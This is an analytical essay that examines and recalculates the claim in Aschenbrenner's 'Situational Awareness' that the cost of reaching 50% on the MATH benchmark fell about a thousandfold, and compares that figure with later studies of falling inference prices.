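# The "Situational Awareness" claim that 50% on the MATH benchmark became a thousand times cheaper

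## What the essay claimed and how it used the figure

*Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* is a 165-page series of essays about the future of artificial intelligence that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team and then founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, called the series a useful synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations that relies on "lots of speculation and projection".

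In the opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner argues that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". He measures progress in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, where one OOM is a factor of ten. To show the gains from better algorithms, he looks at what it cost to get about half the problems right on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. He concludes that "Inference efficiency improved by nearly 3 OOMs—1,000x—in less than two years." Inference means running a trained model. So if a run through the test at that level cost $1,000 in mid-2022, the claim is that it cost a dollar or two by mid-2024. The dollar amounts are only an example, since his chart shows relative costs for Google's Minerva, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

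### The MATH benchmark

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems from American contests such as the AMC and the AIME, with 5,000 set aside for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. In one of the easier problems, Tom owns six marbles, three of them yellow and indistinguishable and the other three red, green and blue, and the model must work out how many different pairs he could pick. The answer is seven, made up of one all-yellow pair and six pairs of different colours. The model has to produce an answer without being given options, and a program checks it against the reference answer.

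In 2021 models did very badly on MATH. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, got 5.2%. The best score in the paper was 6.9%, from a much smaller model with extra mathematical training. Scores rose slowly with model size, and Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to reach 40%. GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10^11. They concluded that solving MATH would probably require new algorithms.

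Aschenbrenner quotes that conclusion as an example of misplaced pessimism. The best models' scores rose from about 5% to 50% by mid-2022 and were over 90% by the time he wrote, so that MATH was "basically solved". The quotation is a slightly odd fit for his purpose, because Hendrycks and colleagues ruled out progress from size alone and asked for better algorithms, which he says arrived.

To put 50% in context, he cites two human scores from the same paper, about 40% for a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics and 90% for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both scores are very rough, because Hendrycks and colleagues gave each participant only 20 problems, to be solved by hand in one hour. The student got 8 right, and the medallist got 18, missing the other two through arithmetic errors. The standard error on the student's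 score is about 11 percentage points, so a score of 50% is only weak evidence that a model is better than this student.

The choice of 50% matters more. It was the best score any model had reached in mid-2022, but by 2024 it was far below the best. The comparison is therefore between the top-scoring model of mid-2022 and a small, cheap model from 2024, when scoring 50% had become routine.

### What an answer costs

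Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, the unit of text that models read and write. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* equates a token to three quarters of an English word as a rule of thumb. Output tokens (what the model writes) usually cost several times more than input tokens (the question and any instructions or worked examples). On OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Input stored from an earlier request costs $0.40 per million tokens.

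If the user asks for several answers to the same question in one request, the cost of a problem is roughly:

input tokens × input price + number of samples × output tokens per sample × output price

At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, a 1,000-token prompt costs 0.8 cents and a 500-token answer costs 2 cents, for a total of 2.8 cents. The total rises if the user applies majority voting, which means sampling many answers to one problem and taking the most common. With 64 samples, it is about $1.29 if the user pays for the prompt once and $1.79 if the user pays for it in full every time. The total also rises if the model writes more. If it writes 10,000 tokens before it settles on an answer, a single sample costs about 41 cents, almost 15 times the original 2.8 cents, even though the price per token is the same.

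Differences of this size are common in practice. In a pilot for *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models sitting a graduate economics exam, Claude Opus models had a high price per token but used only about 700 tokens per answer, so each call was cheap, while Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent had a low price per token but averaged more than 10,000. Users never see much of this text. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and the hidden part adds to the bill too. In the runs covered by *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), hidden thinking accounted for a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens.

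Token prices and the cost of reaching a given score therefore need not fall together. *Razavi-Bench* (Zhang, Toomey and Jang, 2026) tested 73 models on 50 questions about analog circuits. For any one question, a fully correct answer had become more expensive, because the length of answers grew faster than token prices fell. Yet the lowest cost of scoring 90% on the whole test fell from $79.33 in June 2026 to $4.77 in November, because much cheaper models had become good enough. Aschenbrenner's figure is also a price at a fixed score, so a comparison of token prices alone is not enough to establish it.

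### Inference efficiency and training efficiency

Aschenbrenner describes his result as a gain in inference efficiency, meaning that a finished model needs less computation to do a task equally well. His forecast is about training efficiency, meaning that training a model to a given level takes less computation.

Training and inference often become more efficient together. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters times the number of tokens it learns from. The computation needed to produce one token of output is roughly proportional to the number of parameters alone. If a discovery lets a model with half the parameters do the same job with the same training data, it halves the computation for both.

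But a developer can also train a small model on far more text than would be economical if training were the only expense. This makes the model cheap to run, but training it costs no less and perhaps more. Conversely, a method that lets a model of the same size learn from half as much data reduces the cost of training but not the cost of each answer. Developers can also make a finished model cheaper to serve without changing how they train it.

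Price is an even less direct measure of efficiency, because it does not measure computation directly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) attribute falling prices to economic forces and better hardware as well as to algorithms, whose contribution they put at about 3x a year. Aschenbrenner introduces his chart as a "drop in price" and, two sentences later, calls the result a gain in inference efficiency.

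### Counting the OOMs

Aschenbrenner calls his forecasting method "counting the OOMs". He splits progress into three parts. The first is physical compute, which he says has grown by about 0.5 OOMs a year for the most advanced systems. The second is algorithmic efficiency, which he says has also grown by about 0.5 OOMs a year. "Effective compute" is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so the OOMs from the two parts add. The third part, "unhobbling", covers techniques that get more out of an existing model, such as letting it reason step by step or use tools. He does not put unhobbling on the same numerical scale.

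*Situational Awareness* estimates that physical compute grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. It attributes another 1 to 2 OOMs to better algorithms, for a total of 4.5 to 6. For the four years after GPT-4, the essay forecasts 3 to 6 more OOMs, with a best guess of about 5. Algorithms account for 1 to 3 of these, with a best guess of about 2, which means that by the end of 2027 it should take about a hundredth of the computation to train a model as good as GPT-4.

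The chapter's section on algorithms opens with the MATH figure, but its rate of 0.5 OOMs a year comes from two studies of training, both involving the research group Epoch AI. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used ImageNet, a standard test in which models classify photographs, to estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given accuracy halved every nine months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) made a similar estimate for text by fitting an equation to over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The equation predicts a model's error from its size and its training data, with an extra term that lets each parameter and each piece of data count for more as the years pass. The size of that term implied that the computation required for a given performance had halved about every eight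 months.

Nine months is about 0.40 OOMs a year and eight months about 0.45, so Aschenbrenner's 0.5 rounds both up. The rounding is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% confidence intervals are 4 to 25 months for images and about 5 to 14 months for text. Aschenbrenner says the language estimate has the wider error bars, but its published interval is the narrower of the two. Over four years, the interval for text is 1.0 to 2.9 OOMs, which almost exactly matches his forecast of 1 to 3, though he may not have derived it that way.

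The MATH illustration implies a much faster rate than any of these. Three OOMs in two years is 1.5 OOMs a year, three times the rate Aschenbrenner extrapolates. The last column of the table shows what each rate would give if it held for four years. The MATH entry in that column is only for comparison, because Aschenbrenner never projects that figure forward.

| Estimate | What fell | Halving time | OOMs a year | Gain over four years |
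| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH illustration, Situational Awareness | Cost of running a model | 2.4 months | 1.5 | 1,000,000x |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training computation, images | 9 months | 0.40 | 40x |
| Ho and colleagues | Training computation, text | 8 months | 0.45 | 64x |
| Aschenbrenner's forecast | Training computation | 7.2 months | 0.5 | 100x |

The studies' omissions probably explain part of the gap. Ho and colleagues measured only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and explicitly excluded later improvements such as step-by-step prompting. According to Aschenbrenner, step-by-step reasoning can be worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematical problems, and better training after the initial phase raised GPT-4's MATH score from about 50% to 72%. He classes both as unhobbling, so the MATH figure mixes two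 categories that his forecast keeps separate.

Another part may come from the choice of threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that measuring progress at a single benchmark score gives results that depend heavily on the score chosen. In their ImageNet example, the estimated halving time is 7.7 months at 60% accuracy and 0.67 months at 88%, because early models could hardly reach the higher score with any amount of computation. Their example concerns training, but the same effect plausibly applies to running costs, and 50% on MATH was a very hard target in 2022.

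The slower rate is also open to doubt. Ho and colleagues caution that their data show no gains as large as their trend implies over a decade, and that their work gives no compelling evidence that very small models can match much larger ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) later found that gains in training efficiency depend heavily on scale and come in jumps. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the training estimates as roughly consistent with the part of the fall in prices that comes from better algorithms, with both close to 3x a year.

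### The hedges, and where they lapse

Aschenbrenner labels the MATH chart a "rough estimate". He writes that gains in inference efficiency "may or may not correspond" to gains in training efficiency, which are harder to infer from public data. In the same sentence he says the numbers clearly show that an enormous amount of algorithmic progress is "possible and happening". This is a fairly modest use of the thousandfold figure, since his estimate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year would not change if the true number were 100.

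Elsewhere in the chapter, he does use prices to estimate algorithmic progress in training. GPT-4 cost about as much per token at release as GPT-3 had, although it was far more capable. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, a rule for dividing computation between model size and data, the number of parameters should grow by half as many OOMs as effective compute, and running costs should rise with it. Running costs stayed flat, so algorithmic gains must have offset the rise, which suggests that they accounted for roughly half the growth in effective compute. He calls this calculation "very naive" and lists reasons it could be wrong, including savings that apply only to running a model.

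Aschenbrenner mentions prices again in his forecast. He concedes that efficiencies will get harder to find, but expects growing investment in money and talent to make up for it, and adds in parentheses that the gains in inference cost, at least, "don't seem to have slowed down at all". This is weak support for a forecast about training because, as he has already said, running costs can keep falling while training efficiency slows.

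Aschenbrenner uses the figure again in the next chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, where he argues that AI systems able to do AI research could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He thinks the most important obstacle is probably that these automated researchers would have no more computing power for their experiments than human researchers do. Part of his answer is that they would soon reduce the computing power each experiment needs. He cites the "near-1000x cheaper inference" on MATH and a more general tenfold gain over the previous year, and credits both to "mere-human algorithmic progress". He expects automated researchers to find similar gains quickly and so run 100 times as many experiments.

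Inference costs do matter for some of those experiments. He has in mind new kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by making many attempts and being rewarded for the good ones, so cheaper inference allows more attempts. But the argument depends on the fall in cost coming from discoveries that researchers could repeat. Savings from better chips or thinner profit margins would not help them, and in this passage he attributes the whole fall to algorithms.

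## How the thousandfold figure was calculated

The calculation is in footnote 12 of the web version of Situational Awareness. Aschenbrenner compares three models that he credits with about 50% on MATH: Minerva 540B (described by Google in June 2022), GPT-4 (released by OpenAI in March 2023) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (released by Google in May 2024). He estimates that running the test was 20 times cheaper with GPT-4 than with Minerva, and 30 times cheaper with Flash than with GPT-4. Together, these make a 600-fold fall, or 2.8 orders of magnitude (OOMs). "Nearly 3 OOMs" is therefore fair, but the "1,000x" next to it is two thirds too high. Minerva and Flash are about 23 months apart, so the price fell about 28-fold a year.

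Aschenbrenner deliberately rounded down before he multiplied. Without these allowances, the same inputs multiply to between 7,300 and 16,300, so the result depends heavily on which allowances are reasonable.

### From GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Flash

This half of the calculation is simple because both models had list prices. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4. The software developer Simon Willison still listed those prices in March 2024, in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*. Google launched Flash at $0.35 for input and $1.05 for output, and later cut the price. At launch, Flash was about 85 times cheaper than GPT-4 for input and 57 times cheaper for output. Aschenbrenner uses a factor of 30 in case Flash writes longer answers.

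Lowering the ratio to 30 is a generous allowance for longer answers from Flash. If each problem takes an 800-token prompt, including some worked examples, and a 200-token answer, GPT-4 costs 3.6 cents per problem, or $180 for the 5,000 problems in the MATH test set. With answers of the same length, Flash costs $2.45 for the whole set, which is 73 times less. For the ratio to fall to 30, Flash would have to write almost 880 tokens per answer, more than four times as many as GPT-4. A newer model might well write longer answers, but probably not that much longer.

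The comparison holds only for MATH. Aschenbrenner notes that Flash scored roughly midway between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that depends more on knowledge. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public collection of test code and results, lists Flash at 77.9% on MMLU, while GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The price of a model at least as good as GPT-4 in general fell much less. GPT-4o, released the same month as Flash, was 6 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 for input and 4 times cheaper for output, although it was also considerably better (76.6% on MATH).

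### From Minerva to GPT-4

Minerva is a version of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, further trained on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, showed it four worked examples before each problem and let it write up to 512 tokens. It scored 33.6% when it wrote a single answer, choosing the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding), and 50.3% with majority voting over 64 answers. Voting helps because there are many more ways to get a problem wrong than right, so correct answers tend to match.

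Google does not appear to have ever sold access to Minerva, so Aschenbrenner has no price from which to calculate the cost of those 64 answers. He relies on an estimate from an unnamed "knowledgeable friend" that Minerva's base model was probably 2 to 3 times as expensive to run as GPT-4.

This guess is hard to check because OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, architecture or hardware in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). If running costs are proportional to the number of parameters, the guess implies that GPT-4 used the equivalent of 180 to 270 billion parameters for each token. The guess is also about running costs, while $30 and $60 are the prices OpenAI charged. Multiplying the guess by those prices gives a slightly odd quantity, the price OpenAI would have charged for Minerva at the same markup.

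Aschenbrenner uses GPT-4's price to estimate Minerva's, but GPT-4's score on MATH has no effect on the total. If GPT-4 had scored 30%, Flash would still have been 600 times cheaper than Minerva by his method.

### Voting and caching

Naively, 64 answers cost 64 times as much as one. Aschenbrenner points out that they need not, because the prompt is the same for all 64. The computer can process it once, keep the result (this is called caching) and generate every answer from there. Let p be the share of a single answer's cost that goes on the prompt, and q the share that goes on the output. The cost of 64 answers relative to one is then:

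(p + 64q) / (p + q)

Aschenbrenner assumes that output makes up a third of the cost. With p = 2/3 and q = 1/3, the formula gives 22, which he rounds to 20.

One third is a reasonable guess for output's share of the cost. At GPT-4's prices, this means the prompt is four times as long as the answer, as in the example of 800 and 200 tokens. Lewkowycz and colleagues capped the input at 1,024 tokens and the output at 512. If every problem had hit both caps, output would have been half the cost and the ratio would have been 32.5. Answers were presumably shorter than the cap, since the worked examples in the prompt had fairly short solutions.

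The four worked examples, however, are also the same for all 5,000 problems, so whoever runs the test could process them once and reuse them throughout. Suppose the question takes up 100 of the 800 prompt tokens. With the examples cached, a single answer at GPT-4's prices costs 1.5 cents instead of 3.6, mostly for output. Sixty-four answers then cost 51 times as much as one, so the ratio moves back towards 64.

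However, this happens only if GPT-4 gets the same discount. If Minerva's operator caches the examples and GPT-4's customer pays for them every time, the ratio stays at about 21, because the prompt was only 3% of the cost of 64 answers. For comparison with GPT-4's list price, Aschenbrenner's figure seems right.

Multiplying 22 by the friend's guess of 2 to 3 gives 44 to 66, but Aschenbrenner still uses 20, because Minerva seemed to write "somewhat fewer tokens per answer on a quick spot check" and because he wants to be conservative. Shorter answers alone would hardly be enough to bring the ratio down to 20. In the running example, where GPT-4 writes 200 tokens, Minerva would have to average between 56 and 88 tokens per answer.

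So the essay's total does not really depend on the friend being right. Aschenbrenner would have got a ratio of about 20 by assuming that Minerva and GPT-4 cost the same per token and wrote equally long answers. The friend could be wrong by a factor of two or three in the direction that weakens the essay's claim, and the 600 would still hold. With the same 800-token prompt and 200-token GPT-4 answer, the essay's figures imply that a run through the test set costs $3,600 with Minerva, $180 with GPT-4 and $6 with Flash.

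### Whether the models really scored 50%

Aschenbrenner gives two scores for GPT-4, 42.5% before its release and 52.9% "in early 2023". The 42.5% appears to come from "Sparks of AGI", a paper by Microsoft researchers who had access to an early version of the model. *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists the same number but credits it to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*.

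The "early 2023" date for GPT-4's 52.9% is probably wrong. Google researchers published that score in *Gemini* (2023), their report on the first Gemini models, and wrote that they had collected it through OpenAI's API in November 2023, using four worked examples. Anthropic printed the same score in its Claude 3 results table in March 2024. *Anthropic release Claude 3 claims greater than GPT-4*, a forum post from the time, attributes most of the GPT-4 results in that table to the original March 2023 version, which may be where "early 2023" came from. Both accounts could be true if Google tested the March version in November.

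GPT-4 could reach 50% soon after its release. In April 2023 Zheng and colleagues reported 50.4% from a single greedy answer per problem, using worked examples with long, complex solutions. They raised this to 53.9% by feeding the model's previous answers back to it as hints until it gave the same answer twice in a row, which took an average of 2.8 requests per problem instead of one. Scores varied widely by subject. With a single answer, GPT-4 got 72% in prealgebra and 23% in intermediate algebra.

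It is not clear how much of the gap between 42.5% and 50.4% comes from the prompt and how much from changes to the model before release. The split doesn't affect the total, because GPT-4 is only an intermediate step in the calculation.

Flash's score matters because Flash is the end point of the comparison. Aschenbrenner uses 54.9% without naming a source. *simple-evals* gives 40.9% in a list of scores for other companies' models, and marks the prompts used for those scores as unknown. If the lower score is right, Flash did not reach 50%, and the comparison fails as stated.

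The lower score, 40.9%, is a bit puzzling because under OpenAI's own rule a published score of 54.9% should have replaced it. In a footnote to *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), its announcement of a small, cheap model, OpenAI says that for competitors' models it takes the highest of three scores: the developer's own, the one on the public HELM leaderboard, and the one from OpenAI's own test. Prompts may account for some of the difference, since OpenAI warns that results are sensitive to them and prefers to give the model no worked examples.

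Using GPT-4o mini in place of Flash avoids this problem. OpenAI released it in July 2024, two months after Flash, at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and measured its MATH score at 70.2%. If it also needs the 880 tokens per answer that Aschenbrenner's allowance implies for Flash, it is about 56 times cheaper than GPT-4 on the running example. If his factor of 20 holds too, it is about 1,100 times cheaper than Minerva. So even if he was wrong about Flash, his method gives a thousandfold fall in cost just over two years after Minerva.

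### The choice of 50%

Google's Minerva reached 50%, the record in mid-2022, only when its largest version answered each problem many times and the most common answer was used. OpenAI's latest public model at the time, davinci-002, scored 19.1% when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it.

Minerva 540B also scored only just above 50%. Lewkowycz and colleagues graded its answers with software that recognises equivalent formulas, and they estimate that this raised the score by about one percentage point compared with text matching. With text matching, the model would probably have scored just below 50%.

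A smaller Minerva model shows how much the last few points cost. The version with 62 billion parameters reached 43.4% with 256 votes per problem. Lewkowycz and colleagues found that on MATH, 64 votes give 97% of the accuracy of a large number of votes, so with 64 votes this model should score about 42%. Minerva 540B has 8.6 times as many parameters. If the cost of each token is proportional to parameters, and the answers are equally long, going from 42% to 50% made the run 8.6 times as expensive.

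Erdil and Besiroglu found the same kind of threshold effect for training on ImageNet. The table shows how this effect changes the total, alongside Aschenbrenner's allowances. The last column replaces Minerva 540B with the 62-billion-parameter version and changes nothing else.

| Allowances | Minerva 540B to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to Flash | Total at 50% | Total at about 42% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
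| None | 128–192x | 57–85x | 7,300–16,300x | 840–1,900x |
| Prompt cached within each problem | 44–66x | 57–85x | 2,500–5,600x | 290–650x |
| Aschenbrenner's figures | 20x | 30x | 600x | 70x |

For a target of 50%, Aschenbrenner's figure is conservative, as he claims. An efficient operator would have saved money by caching, so the middle row is probably the best reading of his inputs, and it is 4 to 9 times higher than his result. The main remaining uncertainties are the friend's guess and the length of the answers.

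A target of 42% removes most of that margin. The middle row drops to between 290 and 650, which happens to include the essay's 600, and his own figures give only 70. The last column is somewhat unfair to him if Flash scored 54.9%, because a cheaper model might have managed 42% by May 2024, making the price fall larger. But if OpenAI's 40.9% is the right score for Flash, 42% is the fairer target.

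## What later price studies found

Aschenbrenner compared three models, one of which never had a price. Researchers have since made similar comparisons using list prices for dozens of models. Most of them measured, as he did, how fast the price of a given score falls, and their estimates range from under 2x to 900x a year.

Token prices alone have fallen more slowly than most of those estimates suggest. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) tracks what companies charge per token, regardless of what the model can do. The median input price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or about 4x a year. The paper also reports a 600-fold fall from GPT-3 in June 2020 to Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, which happens to match Aschenbrenner's figure but took almost five years instead of two. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also far better than GPT-3, so someone who only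 needed GPT-3's level of performance could have saved even more with a weaker, cheaper model.

### Epoch AI's token prices

The best-known study is Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), by Ben Cottier and three colleagues. They combined their own data with prices and scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. For each of six benchmarks, they used record-setting scores as thresholds. For each threshold, they kept every model that reached it at a lower price than any earlier model. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those prices, requiring at least four points, to get the annual rate of decline.

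They blend three parts input price with one part output price, so GPT-4's $30 for input and $60 for output become $37.50. They left out reasoning models because those models' long answers make token prices misleading.

Cottier and colleagues found that prices fell by between 9x and 900x a year, with a median of 50x. When they excluded data from before January 2024, the median rose to 200x, though they were unsure whether the fastest falls would last. The essay's rate of about 28x a year is within the range they found and below both medians.

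The closest match to the essay's threshold is their series for models scoring at least 44% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH.

| Cheapest model so far at 44% or better | Date in Epoch's data | Blended price per million tokens | MATH-500 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June version) | June 2023 | $3.25 | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November version) | November 2023 | $0.75 | 44% |
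| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | $0.10 | 50% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | September 2024 | $0.08 | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | October 2024 | $0.07 | 70% |

The price fell 46-fold in just under 16 months, and the fitted line falls about 18x a year. That is slower than the essay's rate, probably because the series starts a year after Minerva and with a model that was already cheap. In June 2023 GPT-4 cost more than 11 times as much per token as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and a buyer who wanted 50% on MATH would probably have had to pay for GPT-4. From GPT-4 to Flash-8B the price fell about 570-fold in 19 months, or nearly 60x a year. Raising the threshold by six points, to 50%, therefore roughly triples the rate of decline.

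Prices fell much faster at higher scores. At 74%, the price starts at $15 with GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 and ends at $0.12 with Microsoft's Phi 4 in December 2024, and the fitted line falls about 170x a year. At 79%, the price starts at $7.50 with GPT-4o in May 2024 and also ends with Phi 4, and the fitted line falls about 700x a year.

I would be wary of the 700x.

The price actually fell 63-fold over seven months, and the trend line is fitted to four models, the fewest Epoch allows. GPT-4o mini accounts for a 29-fold drop in the first two months, and the price roughly halved over the next five. By the end of 2024, the three series had nearly converged, at $0.07 for a score of 44% and $0.12 for both 74% and 79%. The rates of decline differ mostly because the first models to reach each score had different prices and release dates.

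Epoch's table lists Gemini 1.5 Flash at $0.13 in May 2024, which looks wrong. The launch prices, which Verdict also reports, were $0.35 for input and $1.05 for output, or about $0.53 blended. The $0.13 figure matches the prices of $0.075 for input and $0.30 for output that took effect on 12 August 2024, as given in Google's *Gemini 1.5 Flash price drop with tuning rollout complete, and more*. Under Epoch's rule, a price change should get a separate entry with its own date.

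The error hardly affects the 44% series. Using $0.53 for May lowers the fitted rate only from about 18x to 17x, because that point is near the middle of the period. But anyone checking the essay against Epoch's table would find Flash almost 290 times cheaper than GPT-4, when the blended ratio at launch was 71.

Epoch's score of 55% for Flash matches the essay's 54.9% rather than the 40.9% that OpenAI lists. This is weak confirmation, because Epoch fills gaps in its data with developers' own scores and may have used the same number.

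For the last model in the series, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Aschenbrenner's calculation gives a price drop of more than a thousandfold. Google's *Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B is now production ready* lists prices of $0.0375 per million input tokens and $0.15 per million output tokens. With the 800-token prompt from the earlier example and a generous 880 tokens per answer, all 5,000 MATH problems cost about 81 cents. The essay's figures imply $3,600 for Minerva, so the cost fell about 4,400-fold in 27 months. Flash-8B scores 70% on MATH-500.

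### Pricing the whole task

Epoch checked six of its trends for changes in how much models write, and found that the cost of running a whole test had fallen at a similar rate to token prices. In the worst case, the cost fell 200x a year while the token price fell 400x. The study excluded reasoning models, so the check provides little evidence about them.

To account for failed attempts, *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of one attempt by the probability that it succeeds. If an attempt costs one cent and is right a quarter of the time, a correct answer costs four cents on average. This cost is infinite for a problem that no model can solve, so the paper adds the option of a human expert, who is assumed to be always right and to charge a market rate. It then takes the cost of the cheapest option for each problem and averages these costs over the benchmark.

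Erol and colleagues used ten models released between May 2024 and February 2025 and found that the cost halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500 and every 7.1 months on the harder AIME 2024. Gundlach and colleagues convert these halving times to annual declines of 24.5x and 3.23x. The conversion slightly overstates the declines, because Erol and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off at a floor, and their halving times describe only the part of the cost above it.

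The 24.5x figure is close to the essay's 28x partly by coincidence. An average MATH-500 problem cost $2.06 with GPT-4o mini and the expert available, and $0.96 with GPT-4o and the expert. GPT-4o costs far more per token, but it leaves fewer problems to the expert, who costs much more than the tokens. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, brought the cost down to $0.21. So this measure fell mainly because models solved more problems, while the essay's fell because a cheap model could match an expensive one. Erol and colleagues estimate that reasoning models lowered the final MATH-500 cost by 74%, and lightweight models by only 3%.

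Their results on majority voting are more directly relevant to the essay. Taking three or four votes did not lower the cost of a correct answer on any of their six datasets. They did not test 64 votes, the number Minerva used, but Minerva's method was probably a very expensive way to reach 50%, which made a large fall in cost easier.

Gundlach and colleagues come closer to repeating Aschenbrenner's calculation on newer models. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used in Epoch's benchmark runs by the lowest price available, which they recovered from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website. Their data cover April 2024 to November 2025. They estimated how the cost of a run with a given score changed over time, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

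The cost fell 5.3x a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions (90% confidence interval 2.4x to 11.5x), and 11.7x a year on a mock AIME (5.3x to 25.9x). Even the upper end of the AIME interval is just below the essay's rate. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering, the estimate is 4.7x a year, but it is based on 13 observations and its interval runs from a rise in cost to a 32-fold fall.

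They give three reasons why their rates are so much lower than Epoch's: they count all the tokens a model uses, they start later, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The later start is hard to reconcile with Epoch's data, in which prices fell faster after January 2024, but it could still be a correct explanation if the decline slowed during 2025.

Costs can fall quickly even when every token is counted. WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and revises it in response to feedback. GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task, and Llama 3.3 70B matched its score for about $0.0014. Across all score levels, the cost of reaching a given score halved roughly every two months from mid-2023 to mid-2025, or fell about 65x a year. Different ways of fitting the trend give 33x to 146x a year. These figures use mid-2025 prices even for older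 models, which may distort the results for open-weight models, since hosting companies could have changed their prices.

### Why the rates differ

| Measurement | What the price covers | Period | Fall per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Situational Awareness, MATH at 50% | Whole test, partly estimated | 2022–24 | 28x |
| Epoch AI, MATH-500 at 44% | Tokens | 2023–24 | 18x |
| Epoch AI, MATH-500 at 74% | Tokens | 2023–24 | 170x |
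| Epoch AI, MATH-500 at 79% | Tokens | 2024 | 700x |
| Epoch AI, median over six benchmarks | Tokens | 2021–25 | 50x |
| Erol and colleagues, MATH-500 | Correct answer, with expert as fallback | 2024–25 | 24.5x |
| Erol and colleagues, AIME 2024 | Correct answer, with expert as fallback | 2024–25 | 3.2x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | Whole test | 2024–25 | 5.3x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, mock AIME | Whole test | 2024–25 | 11.7x |
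| WeirdML | Whole task | 2023–25 | 65x |

The essay's rate is a little above the two closest MATH-500 measurements. It is well above the whole-test rates for 2024 and 2025, but below Epoch's median and the WeirdML rate.

Much of the variation seems to come from where each series starts. Epoch's series, the WeirdML curves and Aschenbrenner's comparison all start from scores that were records at the time. Often only a large, expensive model can reach a record score at first, and the price drops sharply once a smaller model reaches it too. Gundlach and colleagues pool many score levels, including some that models had passed long before. When they split GPQA Diamond into score bands, the cost fell 31x a year in the highest band and 1.7x a year in the lowest.

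The price of reaching a score that was recently a record could plausibly fall about 30x a year, at least for the first year or two. For a typical score, or for work that needs reasoning models, 5x to 10x a year is a better guess. The subject matters too, but it is hard to tell how much because the studies differ in so many other ways.

### The rising cost of record scores

All of these rates describe price changes after a model has reached a given score. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by 3x to 18x a year. That trend rests on only seven record holders on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two benchmarks. Both trends can be real. If inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, setting a record costs ten times more.

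They also estimated how fast scores rise when spending stays the same. On GPQA Diamond, progress among the most cost-effective models was about half as fast once they controlled for cost. On the other two benchmarks, the difference was much smaller.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that this burden will last. He thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well, so users must pay for those outputs to get the benefit. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its users, but each use of the model adds inference costs. Ord also reads OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, as showing that reinforcement learning scales poorly. On AIME, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take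 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

Replying in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain agrees that new capabilities can be expensive at first but doubts that they stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The cost fell only about threefold, because each token cost a little over three times as much. At that rate, the cost would fall about 5x over a full year, at the lower end of the 5x to 10x that Denain gives as a very rough general trend. The saving came from shorter answers, whereas in the essay's comparison it came from cheaper tokens and from no longer needing 64 answers per problem.

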